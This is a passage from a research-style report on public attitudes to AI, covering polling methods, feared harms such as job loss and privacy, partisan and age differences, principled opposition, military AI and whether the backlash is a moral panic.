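The result is about 35% if $x$ is zero and about 85% if $x$ is 100%. The true figure could therefore be half of Google's, but even the lowest value is slightly above the American 33%. This range assumes that Indians who join online panels resemble other Indians who are online, which is doubtful.

Pew's 2025 survey offers a better check, because Pew interviews Indians face to face and can reach people who are offline. Only 19% were more concerned than excited, so India's low level of concern is not just a product of online sampling. Low concern does not imply enthusiasm, though, particularly where most people have heard little about AI. In Brazil, the polling method may explain conflicting results, since Pew interviews people in person and found much concern, while Public First, which usually polls online, found a favourable public. China's position is the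 least certain, because Pew does not poll there and the very high Chinese figures come from online panels.

The British government's tracker has a milder version of the problem. Its main sample is online, so the government adds about 200 telephone interviews with people who have little experience of the internet.

### Translation and answer style

Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, point out that a question that is clear in one country may confuse people in another. Even an accurate translation can change the strength of a word. If a language's usual word for "concerned" is closer to "alarmed", fewer people will choose it.

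People in some countries are also readier to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Suppose a fraction $a$ of respondents agree with everything and a share $t$ of the others agree sincerely. The survey will record

$$a+(1-a)t$$

Two countries with the same opinions can get different survey results if people in one are more likely to agree with any statement they are given. If 50% of people in each country would agree based on their opinions, but 20% in one country agree automatically and nobody does in the other, the survey will record 60% and 50%. Subtracting the answers to two statements removes most of this error, because automatic agreement raises both. A country's excitement minus its nervousness is therefore safer to compare than its excitement alone. Automatic agreement also complicates the finding in Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) that excitement and nervousness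 are nearly equal worldwide and "often felt by the same people". Many people surely do have mixed feelings, but automatic agreement would produce the same result.

Pew avoids this problem by asking people to choose between feelings, but its interview methods vary by country. Baptist News Global's *Worldwide, both Israel and Netanyahu are not liked* describes the spring 2026 survey as a mix of face-to-face, telephone and online interviews. Americans answer Pew online, in private. If people are more polite about AI when speaking to an interviewer, Pew's figures will overstate how negative Americans are compared with people in countries where it interviews in person.

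A gap of five points between two countries could easily come from translation or the type of interview. A gap of 30 points between the United States and India is too large for these problems to explain easily, especially when several surveys find a gap in the same direction. For many countries, researchers have little to check a poll against. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which 28.3% covered the United States and only 10.4% compared countries.

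### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

Asking the same questions twice in one country avoids most of these problems, because quirks of translation or answer style should affect both rounds alike. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) did this in Switzerland for *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, before and after ChatGPT's launch. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and another 1,488 in July and August 2023. A polling company filled quotas for age, gender and language region, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

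Respondents read a definition of AI with examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars. They then judged how acceptable AI was in seven kinds of decision and how much control people should keep. The four levels of control ran from humans deciding alone to AI deciding alone.

The share calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share wanting humans to decide without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. Both rises are more than twice the margin of error for a change between random samples of this size, which is about three points. That margin is only a rough guide here because quota samples aren't random. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven kinds of decision.

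Wanting AI to have no part in a decision is closer to opposition than the concern that Pew measures. The change in Swiss answers coincided with the jump in concern that Pew recorded in the United States after ChatGPT came out. Because the survey defined AI, it is also less likely that the answers changed only because the Swiss had a different technology in mind the second time.

Baumann and colleagues can't show that ChatGPT caused the decline in Swiss acceptance of AI, because there was no comparable group of Swiss people who hadn't heard of it. News coverage of AI in Switzerland tripled over the period, so people may have been reacting to the coverage more than to the chatbots. Acceptance also fell unevenly, which widened the gaps by gender, education and language region.

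## Which harms and benefits do people see in AI?

Americans most often expect AI to take jobs, make their personal data less secure and weaken human skills. Those who see large benefits mostly hope it will save time or speed up medicine and science. The ranking of fears depends a good deal on whether pollsters name the harms or let people name their own.

### What people fear

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in which 57% rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high. Pew asked people to explain their ratings in their own words. Among those who rated the risks as high, the most common reason, given by 27%, was that AI erodes human abilities and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Eighteen percent mentioned false information, 17% doubted that people can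 control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other misuse.

The fear of losing control looks far more common when a pollster brings it up. The 17% who mentioned it unprompted are about 10% of all adults, and one man among them was mainly worried that regulators would be too slow. In the AP-NORC poll, however, about eight in ten adults called human control of AI highly important. People can sincerely agree with that without having thought much about it before.

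Jobs and privacy are the most common concerns when pollsters ask about particular harms. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Quinnipiac University's poll the figure was 70%, up from 56% eleven months earlier, and CBS News (2026) found 65% in May. According to Fortune, about as many Americans want the government to protect workers as want AI kept under human control.

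In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, roughly seven in ten thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought AI would make it more secure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). A Fox News poll of voters found a similar imbalance (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

| Effect of AI on | Worse | Better | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
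| Number of jobs | 71% | 5% | McClain and Park |
| Security of personal information | about 70% | 3% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Education | 64% | 27% | Quinnipiac University |
| Privacy | 63% | 13% | Balara |
| Creative thinking | 53% | 16% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Forming relationships | 50% | 5% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Health care | 45% | 43% | Quinnipiac University |
| National economy | 42% | 27% | Balara |
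| Making difficult decisions | 40% | 19% | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Solving problems | 38% | 29% | Kennedy and colleagues |

The rows are only roughly in order, because some pollsters offered a neutral answer and others didn't. The gap between the two columns is more informative. Almost nobody expects AI to help people form relationships, while opinion on health care is almost evenly split.

The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026. The April 2025 poll also found that Americans largely shared a worry about AI's effect on the youngest generation. A schoolteacher told Pew that children need to develop curiosity and critical thinking with their own brains and to go through the struggle that real learning involves.

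People's fear of false information is partly a fear that they won't recognise it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. In a Quinnipiac poll, 28% said they had shared a video and later found out that AI had generated it.

### What people hope for

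Among the quarter of adults who told Pew that AI's benefits are high, 41% gave efficiency as the reason, and 23% said AI would extend what people and technology can do, for instance by speeding up medical discoveries. One woman hoped for faster diagnosis in rural areas, where patients depend on what their local doctor knows.

Most chatbot users say chatbots help their productivity. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults say this, while 5% say chatbots hurt their productivity. Since 49% of adults use chatbots, the 30% is about six in ten users.

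People hope AI will improve medicine, but most want a human involved too. Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted to rely on both, 14% on a human alone and only 3% on the AI alone.

### Harm to society and harm to oneself

People expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found a similar pattern, though it asked about the average American instead of the respondent. In that survey, 49% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 35% thought so for the average American.

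People's expectations for society and for themselves differ most on jobs. In a Quinnipiac poll, 70% of adults said AI will reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. Both views could be right. If AI removed a fifth of all jobs, those who predicted fewer jobs would be correct, yet four in five workers would keep theirs.

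People's views of AI also depend on how far ahead they are looking. In a late 2025 Fox News poll, employed voters said by 51% to 39% that AI was good for their current job, but by 48% to 43% that it was bad for their long-term career.

### Which uses people accept

Most Americans accept AI for analysing data and reject it in intimate matters. In Pew's 2025 survey, 74% said AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, 70% in searching for financial crimes and 66% in developing medicines. Only 27% supported this for governing the country. Two-thirds wanted AI to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% wanted no role for it in advising people about their faith in God.

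Biały and colleagues conclude from their review that people are more supportive of AI where it assists humans and more sceptical where it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. Much of the polling fits this pattern. Eighty percent of Americans told Quinnipiac they would be unwilling to work under an AI supervisor, and 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, while 36% supported it. But 61% told Pew that AI should help identify criminal suspects, a use that also has consequences for civil liberties.

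Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to predict such judgements. They listed 100 ways to use or treat AI and recruited 600 Americans, balanced by sex, age and political affiliation, from an opt-in panel. After they excluded careless respondents and suspected bots, 589 people remained. Each person saw 12 items and ticked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or a threat to accountability. They then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

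| Use or treatment of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons | 1.31 |
| Letting AI set criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 |
| Having a robot care for children | 1.89 |
| Letting AI make hiring decisions without human review | 2.73 |
| Relying on AI for medical advice without a professional | 2.98 |
| Letting AI grade students without human review | 3.23 |
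| Letting AI drive a car with nobody on board | 3.43 |
| Replacing a worker because AI is more efficient | 3.68 |
| Relying on AI for emotional support in a crisis | 4.25 |
| Using AI to monitor employees' productivity | 4.56 |
| Thanking an AI assistant | 6.01 |

The researchers predicted the average rating of each of the 100 items using a formula fitted to the other 99. The five qualities accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average ratings. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%, so people's objections go beyond weighing risks against benefits.

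For the 40 uses by organisations, the fitted formula is

$$A = 5.92 - 1.64R + 1.05B - 2.27D - 2.62U - 0.99L$$

where $A$ is the average rating and the other letters are the shares of people who called the use risky ($R$), beneficial ($B$), dishonest ($D$), unnatural ($U$) or a loss of accountability ($L$). For hiring without human review, those shares were 64%, 45%, 27%, 51% and 68%. The formula gives 2.72, and the actual rating was 2.73.

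It is less accurate for replacing a worker, where it gives 4.05 and people's average rating was 3.68. This may be because none of the five qualities directly covers the harm to the person who loses the job. But only about 70 people rated each item, so part of the gap could be chance.

A more serious problem is that the same people judged both the qualities of each use and its acceptability. Someone who dislikes robot childminders may tick "risky" and "unnatural" just to express that dislike. Eriksson and colleagues checked this by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, which removes most of the effect. The five qualities then accounted for 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot, but the 91.4% figure probably overstates how well moral perceptions explain acceptance. The formula also predicts average ratings, and individuals differ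 widely. Differences between the uses account for only 37% of the variation in individual ratings.

### People's reasons for and against specific uses

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked each of 197 people from the same opt-in panel about either five jobs AI could do, such as lawyer and telemarketer, or five AI tools for personal health. Participants said whether developers should build each system, why, and what would change their mind.

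The paper codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, so the health tools' average of 0.68 means that 84% said yes, compared with 59% for the jobs. Support ranged from 93% for a nutrition planner to 38% for an AI elementary school teacher. Support for an AI IT specialist was 83%, so people don't object to every machine that does a human's job.

The researchers then checked a language model against 100 answers that people had labelled, and used it to sort the explanations. In most explanations, people weighed costs against benefits. Explanations based on a rule, such as that a child's teacher ought to be human, were most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%), the two jobs with the least support. These rules are close to principled opposition, and they seem to be more common for work that involves care or judgement.

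When asked what would change their mind, people most often mentioned how well the system worked (53%), followed by its effects on society (42%). For the jobs alone, effects on society came first. This suggests that much opposition depends on AI's outcomes, but the survey may exaggerate how much. It asked everybody to complete a sentence naming a condition, so people with an absolute objection could say so only by ignoring the instruction.

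### Do fears about jobs match the evidence?

Studies published in 2026 find some signs of trouble for young workers but no general loss of jobs. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. An exposed job is one with many tasks that AI could do.

In *Generative AI* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but it did not detect a fall in total headcount. Employers can make fewer permanent hires without reducing headcount if fewer of their existing staff leave or if they offer temporary contracts instead.

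Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a study of only the exposed jobs could mistake a weak youth job market for an effect of AI. The French and American results are less open to this objection because both compare groups, but exposed occupations may have been shrinking for other reasons.

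The 71% who expect fewer jobs could still be right, because Pew asked them about the next 20 years. But this evidence counts against the belief that AI has already put large numbers of people out of work. The fear of job losses has the most support where it concerns young people's first jobs. The share of adults under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

### Why do use and disapproval rise together?

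Quinnipiac University asked about use and attitudes in the same two polls.

| Share of adults | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI for school or work projects | 24% | 27% |
| Say they have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
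| Say AI's leaders do not represent their interests | 37% | 47% |

Some people who use AI must also expect it to do more harm than good. In March 2026, 27% of adults had never used AI and 4% gave no answer. Even if everyone in both groups expected more harm than good, 24% of adults would still be users who expect more harm, which is about a third of all users.

Most of the growth in AI use looks voluntary. In Quinnipiac's polls, use for researching topics people were curious about rose by 14 points, while use for school or work projects rose by only 3. Use for data analysis rose by 10 points, and some of that is surely for work. Landymore (2026), in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, suggests that people may feel compelled to use AI and notes that many have to use it at work. That must be true of some people, and Pew found that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for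 work.

Expectations of harm rose 11 points while trust barely moved, which suggests that the rise did not come from people discovering AI's mistakes as they used it. People who say they know a great deal about AI are more likely than those who say they know hardly anything to trust its information most of the time or more (25% against 12%). They are also more likely to be very concerned about AI (50% against 31%), so their concern is probably not mainly about wrong answers.

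A better explanation for why people use AI they oppose is that the user gets the benefit while everyone shares the harm. A student who uses a chatbot for an essay gets all of the time saved, while any decline in the value of a degree affects every student. A student who refused would lose an evening and protect almost nobody. In the study by Mun and colleagues, 43% said they would use an AI elementary school teacher but only 38% thought anyone should develop one, so at least some people would use a system they didn't think should be developed.

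This account doesn't easily explain the answers to Quinnipiac's main question, which was about people's own daily lives. It also fits young adults poorly. In Pew's February survey, 66% of those under 30 used chatbots, but 37% expected AI to harm them personally and only 20% expected it to benefit them. Timing may explain these results, since a chatbot can help students with their homework now and still threaten their future careers. Distrust of the people in charge could also contribute, since it grew almost as much as expectations of harm did.

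Using AI doesn't seem to turn people against it. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of its uses (a correlation of 0.22), and Mun and colleagues found the same for frequent users. As with Gallup's 37-country survey, neither result shows whether use or approval comes first.

A population can still use AI more and like it less. Suppose that half of adults use AI, and that 30% of users and 60% of non-users disapprove of it, which makes 45% overall. A year later 60% use it, and disapproval has risen by 13 points in both groups. The total is then

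$$0.6\times 43\% + 0.4\times 73\% = 55\%$$

Users are still 30 points less critical than non-users, although use and disapproval have each risen by 10 points.

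## What makes some people oppose AI more than others?

People who think science and technology make the world better usually view AI favourably, and this outlook predicts their opinion of AI better than their sex, age or education does. In the United States, opinion also differs between Democrats and Republicans, although the party that views AI less favourably has changed since 2023.

Nearly all the evidence on who opposes AI is correlational. Researchers can't randomly assign people a party or an age, so a gap between Democrats and Republicans may come from another difference between them, such as where they live. Experiments can only test what researchers control, like the message people read before they answer a question.

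### Party

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI in 2023, but by 2026 this had reversed. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, compared with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in June 2025. Roser notes that in the party figures Pew published in September 2026, the shares were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

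The size of the gap depends on the question. Konduparty reports a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll about job losses in people's own households, and ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* covers a survey of employed people about losing their job or hours. In September, YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

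| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Worried that AI could put someone in the household out of work | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| Worried about losing their own job or hours to AI | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The gap between parties is widest for the most strongly worded answer, so party may affect how strongly people object more than whether they object. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from four different surveys.

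ScienceBlog suggests that Democrats worry more about their jobs because of the industries they tend to work in. That could explain some of the gap, but Democrats worked in much the same industries in 2023, when they were less concerned than Republicans. Political leadership fits the timing of this shift better. According to The Washington Times (2026), Democrats and Republicans viewed AI companies about equally well in 2024, and their views diverged under an administration that promotes AI and has reversed earlier federal oversight.

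Trust in regulators moved in a similar way. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. People seem to trust the government more on AI when their own party is in power.

### Age, sex and education

Age used to predict concern about AI fairly well in the United States, but the gap between the youngest and oldest adults has nearly closed. McClain and Park report the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

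| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

The gap between the oldest and youngest groups narrowed from 20 points in 2024 to 4 points in 2026. Only about a sixth of the under-30 group is replaced in two years, as some people turn 18 and others turn 30, so most of the group's 16-point rise probably came from people changing their minds. Young adults are still more likely than the oldest group to be mainly excited (11% versus 4%).

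Sex seems to matter only in some countries. The Swiss surveys of 2022 and 2023 found a gap between men and women that widened after ChatGPT came out. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used a separate statistical model of views on AI for each of 24 countries. Self-described gender was regularly among the ten best predictors in only five countries.

The evidence on how education is related to opposition to AI is mixed, and even two reports of the same poll differ. Konduparty writes that worry about AI and jobs in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was broadly similar across education levels, while da Costa, in *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*, writes that graduates worried most. Both could be right if graduates were only a few points more worried. Flanders and Nungsari found that people with a university education viewed AI's effect on humanity more favourably,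 but graduates can hold that view and still fear for their own jobs.

### Jobs, trust and knowledge

A poll of registered voters described in AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll* found more concern about being replaced by AI among people with lower household incomes, reaching 41% in households earning under $50,000 a year. This is some evidence against the idea that people worry because AI could do their jobs. Well-paid office workers would then be among the most worried, because a chatbot can attempt many of their tasks. Someone with no savings has more to lose from a month without work, so worry may depend on how much a job loss would hurt as well as how likely it is. A better test would match each person's occupation to a measure of its exposure to AI and then compare people with similar incomes.

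Distrust of the government doesn't necessarily make people concerned about AI. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Three months later, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally concerned about AI. Flanders and Nungsari describe research on content moderation in which people who distrusted human moderators sometimes trusted AI more. People may welcome AI because they trust institutions to control it, or because they hope it will replace institutions they distrust.

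*The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that familiarity makes people dislike AI. In the survey by Gallup and Bentley University, 70% of adults called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up 6 points from 2024, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose over the past year. These national trends can't show that the same people changed in both ways. The people who newly call themselves knowledgeable may all like AI. The share who saw more harm than good had fallen between 2023 and 2025, when Americans were presumably learning about AI too.

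Comparisons between individuals also give mixed results. In Quinnipiac's polling, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried about it but also more inclined to trust it. Experiments suggest that the effect of knowledge depends on what people learn. Flanders and Nungsari cite one in which people turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it did better than humans on average. In other studies, people preferred an algorithm to a human when they thought it was more capable or objective.

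### How attitude scales work

A single survey question is a noisy measure of an attitude, because odd wording or a moment's inattention can change the answer. Psychologists therefore have people rate a series of statements and average the ratings. The General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale, which the psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway introduced in 2020, has 12 positive statements, such as that AI is exciting, and eight negative ones, such as that AI is dangerous. People rate each statement from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5).

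Psychologists usually report how consistent a scale is with a number called alpha. When the statements vary about equally, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

where $k$ is the number of statements and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between pairs of them. With an average correlation of 0.3, eight statements give an alpha of 0.77 and twelve give 0.84. More statements help because random errors tend to cancel out. A high alpha doesn't prove that the scale measures what its name promises, since twelve statements could agree closely with each other and all miss the point.

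Schepman and Rodway score the positive and negative statements separately because the same person can agree with both. Ruth, the imaginary bookkeeper who uses a chatbot and speaks against a data center, might give a 5 to every statement on the scale. If a researcher reversed her ratings of the negative statements and averaged them equally with the positive ones, she would score 3. Her neighbour, who has never thought about AI and answers 3 throughout, would get the same score. Pew's "equally concerned and excited" answer has the same problem, since people with strong mixed feelings and people with hardly any feelings can both choose it.

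Later work by Schepman and Rodway, summarised by Flanders and Nungsari, linked more positive attitudes to AI with greater trust in general, and more negative attitudes with distrust of corporations. If that distrust is a cause of hostility to AI, telling people about AI's benefits may do little to reduce their hostility.

### Are there pro-AI and anti-AI camps?

Supporters and critics of AI differ little in their wider values. Flanders and Nungsari used answers to the World Values Survey from 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey covers beliefs about religion, politics, family and much else, and asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Among people who chose one or the other, 57.4% said good.

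The researchers grouped respondents into eleven profiles by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI, and then compared views of AI across the profiles. Including those answers in the grouping would have helped to create the camps the researchers were looking for.

Across the profiles, the share of people calling AI good ranged from 49.1% to 62.2%. It was lowest among religious people with restrictive views on family morality and highest among secular people who value private choice and have little confidence in institutions. However, three religious profiles came within 2 points of the highest share, and another very secular and liberal profile was below average, at 54.1%. Differences between profiles accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in individual answers, so a typical profile was about 4 points from the average.

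The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better. Given one person who called AI good and one who called it bad, a model with answers to 287 survey questions correctly identified which was which 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the question about science, it was right 75% of the time. The drop is small partly because answers to other questions contain some of the same information.

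This finding is nearly the same as finding that people who like technology like AI. Flanders and Nungsari reply that AI raises its own worries, such as surveillance and machines making decisions, and the link was indeed weak in some groups. Their models also generalized poorly to new countries. When they trained a model on 23 countries and tested it on the remaining one, it was right 65% of the time on average and did little better than guessing in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

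Other reasonable ways of grouping the same people produced profiles with noticeably different members, so the eleven profiles are not naturally distinct types of people. But when the researchers gave every country the same number of respondents and grouped them again, the profiles still accounted for no more than about 1% of the variation. Interviews began in 2024 or 2025, depending on the country, so the study mostly missed the recent split between American parties, and AI could still become a matter of political identity.

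### Principled and outcome-conditional opposition

Some opponents of AI say that no evidence would change their minds. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper, asked Americans about AI in art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI, depending on the use, and most of these opponents said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. If just over half of opponents feel this way about each use, principled opponents make up about 3% to 22% of the public.

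People's moral judgements of the four uses were so closely related that a single underlying attitude explained them best. The researchers take this as a sign that a general moral reaction comes before the reasons. They also measured moral language in 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 (Marginal Revolution, *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Headlines about AI were more moralised than those about vaccines or genetically modified crops, and their moral language increased most sharply in the weeks after ChatGPT's launch.

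The survey probably overstates how many opponents would never change their minds. It asked people to imagine that AI had turned out well, and someone who doesn't believe that may repeat their objection. The study by Mun and colleagues had the opposite bias, because it asked everyone to name something that would change their mind. People may respond to actual evidence of benefits differently from how they said they would in either study.

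It isn't always clear which kind of opposition a person has. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found people generally open to AI handling medical and administrative tasks, but largely unwilling to let it work without human oversight. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with its use for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. One patient may want a doctor to check the machine only because it makes mistakes, while another may think a person should be responsible for medical decisions however accurate the machine is.

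Oldemburgo de Mello, the working paper's first author, accepts in a follow-up essay that principled opposition to AI could be reasonable, but questions whether it is.

### Military AI in nine countries

Principled opposition is easiest to study where the principle is clear, as with machines that kill. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, with 1,000 each from the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. Three were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. The other three involved lethal force and ranged from identifying targets for air strikes to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

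The researchers measured principled opposition by asking how far people agreed with three statements: that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. They used separate sets of questions to measure how beneficial and how risky people thought AI was for society.

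The autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). People's general view of AI's benefits predicted their support for military AI far better than their principles did. The table gives standardised coefficients, which put the predictors on a common scale. A positive coefficient means that people who scored higher on the predictor were more supportive.

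| Predictor | All six uses | Autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is risky for society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

In the original units, someone who rates AI's benefits at 6 instead of 3 is predicted to be about 1.35 points more supportive of military AI overall. The same difference in principled opposition lowers predicted support by only 0.03 points. Principled objections matter mainly for the specific use they concern. For example, someone can object to a machine that kills on its own and, without contradiction, accept one that reads satellite images.

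People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive of its military use, which the researchers had not expected. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may not want their own army to go without it. Some people may also tend to pick high numbers on every scale, whether for benefits, risks or support, which would make risk and support appear to go together. The same habit would hide part of the effect of principled opposition, because agreeing with any of the three statements counts as opposition. The model adjusts for people's other ratings, which should remove some of this bias but perhaps not all.

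### Can safeguards or messages change people's minds?

Safeguards can greatly reduce opposition to an AI project, at least among AI researchers judging an imaginary case. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine working at a technology company whose largest AI model has subjective experience, meaning that it can feel things. Some were told that the company had safeguards against the model having painful experiences, and others that it had none. Among AI researchers, 56% of the 179 told there were no safeguards opposed the project, compared with 18% of the 168 told there were some. The margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

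Most opposition in that group therefore depended on what would happen to the model. AI researchers may be more willing than other people to accept a technical fix, and real safeguards are harder to believe in than those described in an experiment.

*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment in the United States and Britain in which people objected when a political campaign used AI to contact voters. Those who saw AI as risky were especially inclined to avoid the campaign in future. The experimenters could vary the use of AI but not how risky people thought it was, so the link between perceived risk and avoidance is a correlation.

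Messages about extinction don't seem to distract people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They varied how they presented AI's risks to participants, then measured their concerns. Participants who had read apocalyptic warnings still worried about bias, misinformation and job losses, and worried about them more than about catastrophe.

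Warnings about extinction also seem to be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk ranked last in every demographic group. This fits the polling in which voters who expected AI to cause human extinction were hardly more likely than others to rank it as a top issue. But a message test measures people's reactions just after reading, and people who say a message would move them may still not join a protest.

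### Is the backlash a moral panic?

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that the reaction to AI increasingly resembles a moral panic, an outbreak of public alarm out of proportion to the harm that set it off. They accept that the anxieties behind the reaction are genuine and justified, but think "AI" is such a vague target that it becomes a scapegoat for wider economic and political problems. The term can mean a chatbot, a camera or a machine that doesn't exist yet, and protesters carry posters about all of them.

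In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, politicians and the press stir up a panic against some marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix say that the heads of AI companies are stirring up the panic over AI. In their view, warnings that AI could destroy civilisation work as advertising because they imply that the product is very powerful. Protesters who treat AI as a single menacing force then help the companies by repeating the claim.

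Most of the testable parts of this argument fit the evidence poorly. Hoes and Gilardi did not find that warnings of catastrophe reduced concern about present harms, as they would if they drew attention away from those harms. Only about a tenth of Americans mentioned loss of control unprompted when asked for their reasons, fewer than we would expect if such warnings drove the backlash. Acceptance of AI varied enormously between uses in the study by Eriksson and colleagues, so most people don't treat it as one thing. American concern has hardly changed since 2023, which suggests a settled opinion more than a panic.

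The headline study is the best support for the idea of a panic. Moral language about AI jumped within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, before most people could have seen much harm from it. The same researchers also found a single moral attitude, as one would expect if some opponents were reacting to "AI" as a whole.

Opinion surveys of the public can't establish companies' motives, including whether they warn of disaster in order to sell their products. As marketing to the public, the warnings have gone badly, since The Washington Times reports that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies. The warnings could still appeal to investors, and some executives may simply believe what they say.

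### Is it a vocal minority?

In all five probability surveys that Roser compares, more Americans were negative than positive about AI. Posting about AI more often doesn't increase a person's chance of being selected for these surveys, so the results contradict the claim that the backlash comes from a small group of people whose posts spread widely online.

Angry people might be readier to take part once selected. But suppose that only 20% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI and that Pew still recorded 52%. Concerned people would have to be over four times as likely as everyone else to respond:

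$$\frac{0.52/0.48}{0.20/0.80}\approx 4.3$$

That is hard to believe of Pew's panel, whose members agree to take surveys on many subjects.

The claim is more accurate about intense opposition. Only 17% of Americans call AI extremely bad for society, and 6% of voters name it among their top two issues. People who post angrily about AI may well be unusual in how much they care, even though most Americans share their doubts.

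Random sampling also can't show where people got their opinions, so it doesn't rule out that a loud minority persuaded the majority. Across the 24 countries Flanders and Nungsari studied, people with more confidence in social media tended to be more favourable to AI, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

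## Why did data centers become the main target?

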